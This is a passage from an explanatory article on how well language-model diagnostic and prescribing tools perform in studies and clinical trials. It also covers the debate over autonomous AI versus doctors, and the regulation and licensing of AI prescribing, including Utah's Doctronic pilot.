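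The doctors' 20% understates their ability, because they were generalists working without colleagues or reference books on cases the journal had chosen for being puzzling. A family doctor would normally send such a patient to a specialist. The exercise also included no patients with ordinary colds, so it could not measure how often MAI-DxO would look for a rare disease in someone who only needed rest. Still, these models are good at choosing the next question, which was one of the main things the medical versions of Watson could not do well.

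### Real records and real patients

Brodeur's team also tried o1, the full version of o1-preview, on the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model and two experienced doctors each suggested diagnoses from the text available at three points in each visit. Two other doctors scored the suggestions and could almost never tell which came from the model.

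| Exact or very close diagnosis | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| After the emergency doctor saw the patient | 72% | 62% | 53% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 82% | 79% | 70% |

The study had 76 patients, so the model's lead over the first doctor on admission is two patients. Its lead on arrival, when doctors know least, is more convincing. Adam Rodman, one of the study's leaders, told NPR that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department", as Smithsonian Magazine reports. That is a great advance on Watson, which often missed key facts in patients' records.

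But a nurse or doctor had seen the patient and written everything that o1 read. The two doctors in the comparison also worked only from text, so they could not notice that someone looked pale or frightened. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency doctors spend much of their effort deciding whom to treat first and whom to admit, which the study did not test. Arjun Manrai, another of the study's leaders, said he did not think the findings "mean that AI replaces doctors", according to Medical Brief.

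Google's AMIE collects the facts itself by interviewing the patient in a text chat. Peter Brodeur also led its first study with real patients, which ran from April to November 2025 at a Beth Israel clinic. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes how 100 people chatted with AMIE up to five days before an appointment. AMIE chose its questions based on the diagnoses it was considering and the facts it still lacked, then summarized the patient's account so that the patient could correct it. A doctor watched every chat and could stop it if the patient seemed at risk. No doctor had to stop a chat, but they spoke to each patient afterwards and corrected any errors they had noticed.

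Eight weeks later, the team looked up each patient's final diagnosis. AMIE had listed it in 90% of cases and had put it among its first three suggestions in 75%. Reviewers who did not know which work was AMIE's and which was the clinic's rated their diagnoses about equally good and their treatment plans about equally safe. They found the clinic's plans more practical and cost-effective.

The comparison is unfair. The clinic's staff could examine people and order tests, whereas AMIE could only chat. The staff had also received AMIE's conversation and its list of diagnoses before the appointment, which may have contributed to their success. The clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded mental health problems, pregnant patients and people without a computer. The study had no comparison group of patients who did not chat with AMIE, so it cannot show whether AMIE improved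 anyone's care.

### Live care in Nairobi

The largest tests in actual patient care come from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship. The Susskinds expected less-trained staff much like these to take over doctors' work with the help of a diagnostic program. Penda's program, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the officer's notes during the visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one, which the officer must acknowledge before going on. One officer, Njeri, told NPR that it helped her catch a baby's heart defect she would otherwise have missed, according to Michigan Public (2026).

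In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the program. The researchers worked for Penda and OpenAI, but independent doctors reviewed the notes. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors with the program, or about one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. When the clinics telephoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

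Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, a more independent team, then ran a randomized trial, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the program and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other.

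Those raw figures seem to favor working without AI, but the mix of clinics differed between the groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the other. After the team adjusted for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the program may have made no difference.

Officers with AI Consult wrote better notes, and experts were more likely to judge their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate, but patients did not clearly benefit. Perhaps the officers only documented their work better. There was also little room for improvement, because most of these patients had infections, and about 98% of them avoided treatment failure with or without AI. The adjusted estimate corresponds to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.5%,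 a trial would need about 11,000 patients in each group, more than twice as many as this one had. This trial is therefore good evidence against a large short-term benefit, but a small one is still quite possible.

### Patients alone with a chatbot

A patient who uses AI without a doctor has to describe the problem and understand the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026), an Oxford-led study, tested how well people do this. The researchers gave 1,298 British adults invented medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a chatbot built on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A fourth group could use anything they liked, and mostly searched the internet.

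When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People using the same models named one less than 35% of the time, which was worse than people who didn't use them. Those using the models were also no better than the others at deciding what to do.

The conversations had two main problems. In 16 of the 30 that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important facts, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, but users often left it out of their final answers. The chatbots could also be inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

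The participants were imagining an illness, and someone with a real headache might describe it better. But when the team repeated the experiment with language models playing the users, the models did better than the human participants. That is a reason to be cautious about Microsoft's exercise, in which a language model answers every question clearly.

AMIE did much better with real patients, probably in part because it leads the interview instead of waiting for the user to think of the right details. However, its 90% measures only what was on its list. The British study also measured what people concluded from the conversation, which matters more if there is no appointment afterwards.

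Even on their own, the models chose the right course of action only 56% of the time. They were much better at naming what might be wrong than at judging how urgently someone needed help, and a system working without a doctor has to do both.

### Which of Watson's problems remain

All these models are old by the standards of December 2026.

| Study | Models | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Written cases and emergency records | o1-preview, o1 | September and December 2024 |
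| Microsoft's exercise | o3 (with MAI-DxO) | April 2025 |
| AMIE in Boston | Gemini 2.5 Pro | First half of 2025 |
| Both Penda studies | GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| British public | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | April and May 2024 |

Newer models should reason better, since o1-preview more than doubled GPT-4's score on the treatment cases. They are less certain to help the British volunteers, because Bean and colleagues found that a model's score on medical exam questions poorly predicted how well people did with its help. Only a new test with people could show whether newer models would help them.

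Even these older models avoid several of Watson's problems. Sloan Kettering's doctors spent years training Watson on one cancer after another, whereas AMIE used a general model with no extra medical training. Hospitals in Denmark and Asia complained that Watson's advice was too American. Penda put summaries of the relevant clinical guidelines into the model's instructions for each patient. In the randomized trial, the model cost about four cents per patient, while Watson had cost hospitals hundreds of dollars.

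Penda also solved a problem that had troubled medical software since MYCIN. Officers had to click a button to get advice from the first version of AI Consult, much as the nurse in Florida had to ask Watson, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The second version runs in the background and interrupts only when it finds something serious.

Nobody has yet shown that a language model's advice helps patients live longer or recover more often. That was also the main gap in the evidence for Watson. These studies don't test the choice of cancer treatments, which was Watson for Oncology's job. In every study with real patients, the AI's output went through a clinician before it could affect treatment.

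### Whether the doctor improves the machine's answer

Vinod Khosla, who predicted in 2012 that machines would replace most doctors, now argues that the clinician in the middle may do harm. In August 2026 he, his son Neal, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the researcher Abe Baker-Butler made this case in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association (AMA). In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), they write that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks:

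- getting the relevant information from patients
- listing possible diagnoses
- choosing tests
- prescribing treatment that follows guidelines
- managing chronic diseases

They also argue that once AI consistently outperforms doctors, it will do better alone than with a doctor, because doctors who try to correct its errors will usually make things worse. They expect superior autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" kinds of medical work by 2030, according to Advisory Board (2026). Emanuel and Baker-Butler (2026) repeated the forecast in a September STAT article, *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030*. Both Khoslas have money at stake, Vinod as an investor and Neal as head of the medical AI company Curai Health.

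A doctor could make a good machine's results worse by overruling its right answers, and has to be much more careful about this as the machine improves. Suppose the machine is right in a share *a* of cases, and the doctor corrects a share *c* of its mistakes but changes a share *w* of its right answers to wrong ones. Together they are right in *a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *aw* of cases, so the doctor helps only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *aw*. If the machine is right 60% of the time, a doctor who corrects half of its mistakes helps only if they change fewer than one in three of its right answers to wrong ones. The limit falls to one in 18 if the machine is right 90% of the time, and to about one in 200 if it is right 99% of the time.

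Some of the evidence fits this view. On the six diagnostic cases, GPT-4 alone scored 92%, compared with 76% for doctors who could consult it and 74% for doctors who could not. Bean and colleagues cite a similar result, in which AI alone read chest X-rays better than radiologists who had its help. In Nairobi, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and found 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but officers followed it fully only 19.5% of the time. The panel thought the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were justified in just 28% of cases.

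On the five treatment cases, however, doctors with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone and better than doctors without it. The panel in Nairobi also judged 4% of the red alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and an officer should ignore those. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists with AI found more cancers than radiologists without it, though nobody tested the AI alone.

The written tests also gave doctors and the machine the same facts, so a doctor could correct the machine only by reasoning better. In a clinic, the doctor's main advantage is information the machine may lack, such as that the patient limps or cannot afford the drug. That information would raise *c*, and it may explain why reviewers found the Boston clinic's plans more practical than AMIE's. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a commentary in a *BMJ* journal,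 accepts that AI alone can beat people who have access to it, but compares such studies to licensing exams, which test reasoning apart from the rest of practice.

The *JAMA* argument is therefore probably right about work that a sufficiently accurate machine can do entirely from text, but it is much less secure for patients whom somebody needs to see. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, gives medicine's long experience of trying to improve the quality of care as another reason for caution. The Nairobi trial shows why that experience matters, because better decisions on paper did not clearly improve patients' health.

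### The American Medical Association's case

Two days after the *JAMA* article appeared, the AMA, the largest association of American doctors, released a framework that keeps doctors at the center of care. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) says that the aim "is not to preserve every task physicians perform today" and that technology, patients or other staff could take over some of the work. But the AMA wants doctors to help decide which work to hand over, and to remain responsible for patients' trust, clinical judgment and the safe use of the technology. It also asks them to train successors who can still practice independently.

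John Whyte, the association's chief executive, told Owens (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026) that he doubted anyone would want to "be treated by an LLM if you have chest pain". He also said that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practicing medicine.

Chest pain shows why patients need people, since someone has to attach the heart monitor and give the drugs. It is a weaker example of the need for people in diagnosis, because o1's lead over the Boston doctors was largest for patients who had just arrived in the emergency room. The framework says that technology alone cannot provide the judgment patients need, but it offers no evidence for this claim, which Emanuel and the Khoslas dispute. Its argument about accountability is better, because even a very accurate machine will sometimes harm someone, and that person needs somebody to answer for the harm. The AMA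 has not shown that a doctor must do this rather than the company that made the machine.

Both sides worry that doctors who rely on AI will lose their skills. The *JAMA* article treats this as a reason to expect AI to pull further ahead, while the AMA treats it as a reason to protect medical training. Eric Poon of Duke Health had already seen the problem. He told Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, that when the AI is unavailable "everybody is uncomfortable". Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System, was less worried. He had once feared that surgeons who trained on keyhole and robotic operations would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong, but 15 or 20 years later, he said, they rarely need to. His example suggests that losing an old skill can be harmless once it is no longer needed as a backup, but until then patients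 still depend on it.

### License, liability and payment

American law does not yet allow a machine to take a doctor's place, however accurate it is. Perrone (2026) explains in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that state and federal laws let only licensed professionals prescribe drugs. The rules for medical devices also favor software that assists clinicians. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises a clinician from these rules, if the clinician can check the reasons for the advice. Software that treats a patient directly does not qualify for this exemption.

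In August 2026 the Food and Drug Administration issued a discussion paper about judging devices that use generative AI in much the way that examiners judge doctors. Robert Wachter, who had put the "eyeball test" to Khosla and McAfee, has also proposed, with Emanuel and Alon Bergman, a license for clinical AI like the one doctors need, according to Axios. Wachter expects the best care to come from doctors using AI, and he calls care by AI alone medicine's "economy class". Emanuel's *JAMA* article attacks that view.

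A license would suit a general model better than the usual clearance for one narrow use, since such a model can answer questions about almost anything. But unlike a doctor, a model that passes an exam can be replaced overnight by its company, so the examiners would have to decide which changes require a new test.

Liability and payment are also unsettled. According to a summary of the *JAMA* article by epocrates, a medical reference service, liability rules and regulations assume that a human supervises the care, and insurers have no category for care without a clinician. If an AI gives harmful advice on its own, it is unclear whether the patient should sue the company, the clinic or both. A clinic that is paid for each doctor's visit could lose that fee if it let software handle the visit, even if the patient did just as well. Emanuel told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that health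 systems need to deal with such questions now.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah got around the licensing law by using its power to suspend some state rules for companies with promising technology. In January 2026 it did so for Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article in *JAMA Health Forum*, says the program covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Utah agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to the contract.

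The chatbot can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The clinician has therefore already made the diagnosis and chosen the treatment. The chatbot has to detect any change that makes the drug unsafe or unsuitable.

Doctronic is supposed to become independent of doctors in stages. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) explains that in the first phase, a doctor approves every prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews it soon afterwards. The company aims for full automation. In July 2026, Perrone reported that doctors were still reviewing every renewal, so the program had not yet tested AI renewing prescriptions without a doctor's review.

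The evidence for Doctronic resembles the evidence for Watson. In a 2025 study of its own product, Doctronic reported that the AI reached the same diagnosis as clinicians in four out of five urgent cases seen by video or phone, and that its treatment plan matched theirs in 99%. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that these numbers impressed Utah's officials. Both figures measure agreement, so they do not show whether the AI or the clinicians were right.

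Results from the first five months have the same limitation. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. So in about 6 or 7 of every 100 cases, the AI would have renewed a drug when the doctor would not. The doctor's reason could have been minor, such as wanting a routine blood test first, or serious, such as spotting a dangerous interaction. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and knew what the AI had recommended, which may have made them more likely to agree. It would help to know how often two doctors agree about such renewals. The sample was small, and the state has started an independent review.

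Utah's medical licensing board learned about the program from the news. In March 2026, 11 of its members asked the state to stop it because automatic renewals could miss side effects and drug interactions. The five people who oversaw the program were AI specialists, and none was a doctor. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told Perrone that Utah had in effect given a medical license to "something that is not human". He did not object to AI prescribing, but thought it should have to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

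Access to records is another difficulty. A patient may forget to mention a new drug, or may not know that a recent test showed failing kidneys. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the program should require access to the electronic health record kept by the patient's usual clinic. It compared the advantages of access with the information American clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is reasonable, because a busy doctor may also approve a renewal after only glancing at the chart. But a safety check that relies on the patient's memory will miss some of the people who most need it.

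Refusing automatic renewals has risks too. Someone who cannot get or afford an appointment may run out of blood pressure pills and have a stroke. Researchers could compare the risks by randomly assigning patients to automatic or ordinary renewal and counting the treatment gaps, harmful reactions and hospital admissions in each group.

By October 2026, Utah had added pilots with three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and the hospital groups Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). Hospital records could supply some of the missing evidence by showing which patients came in seriously ill after a renewal.
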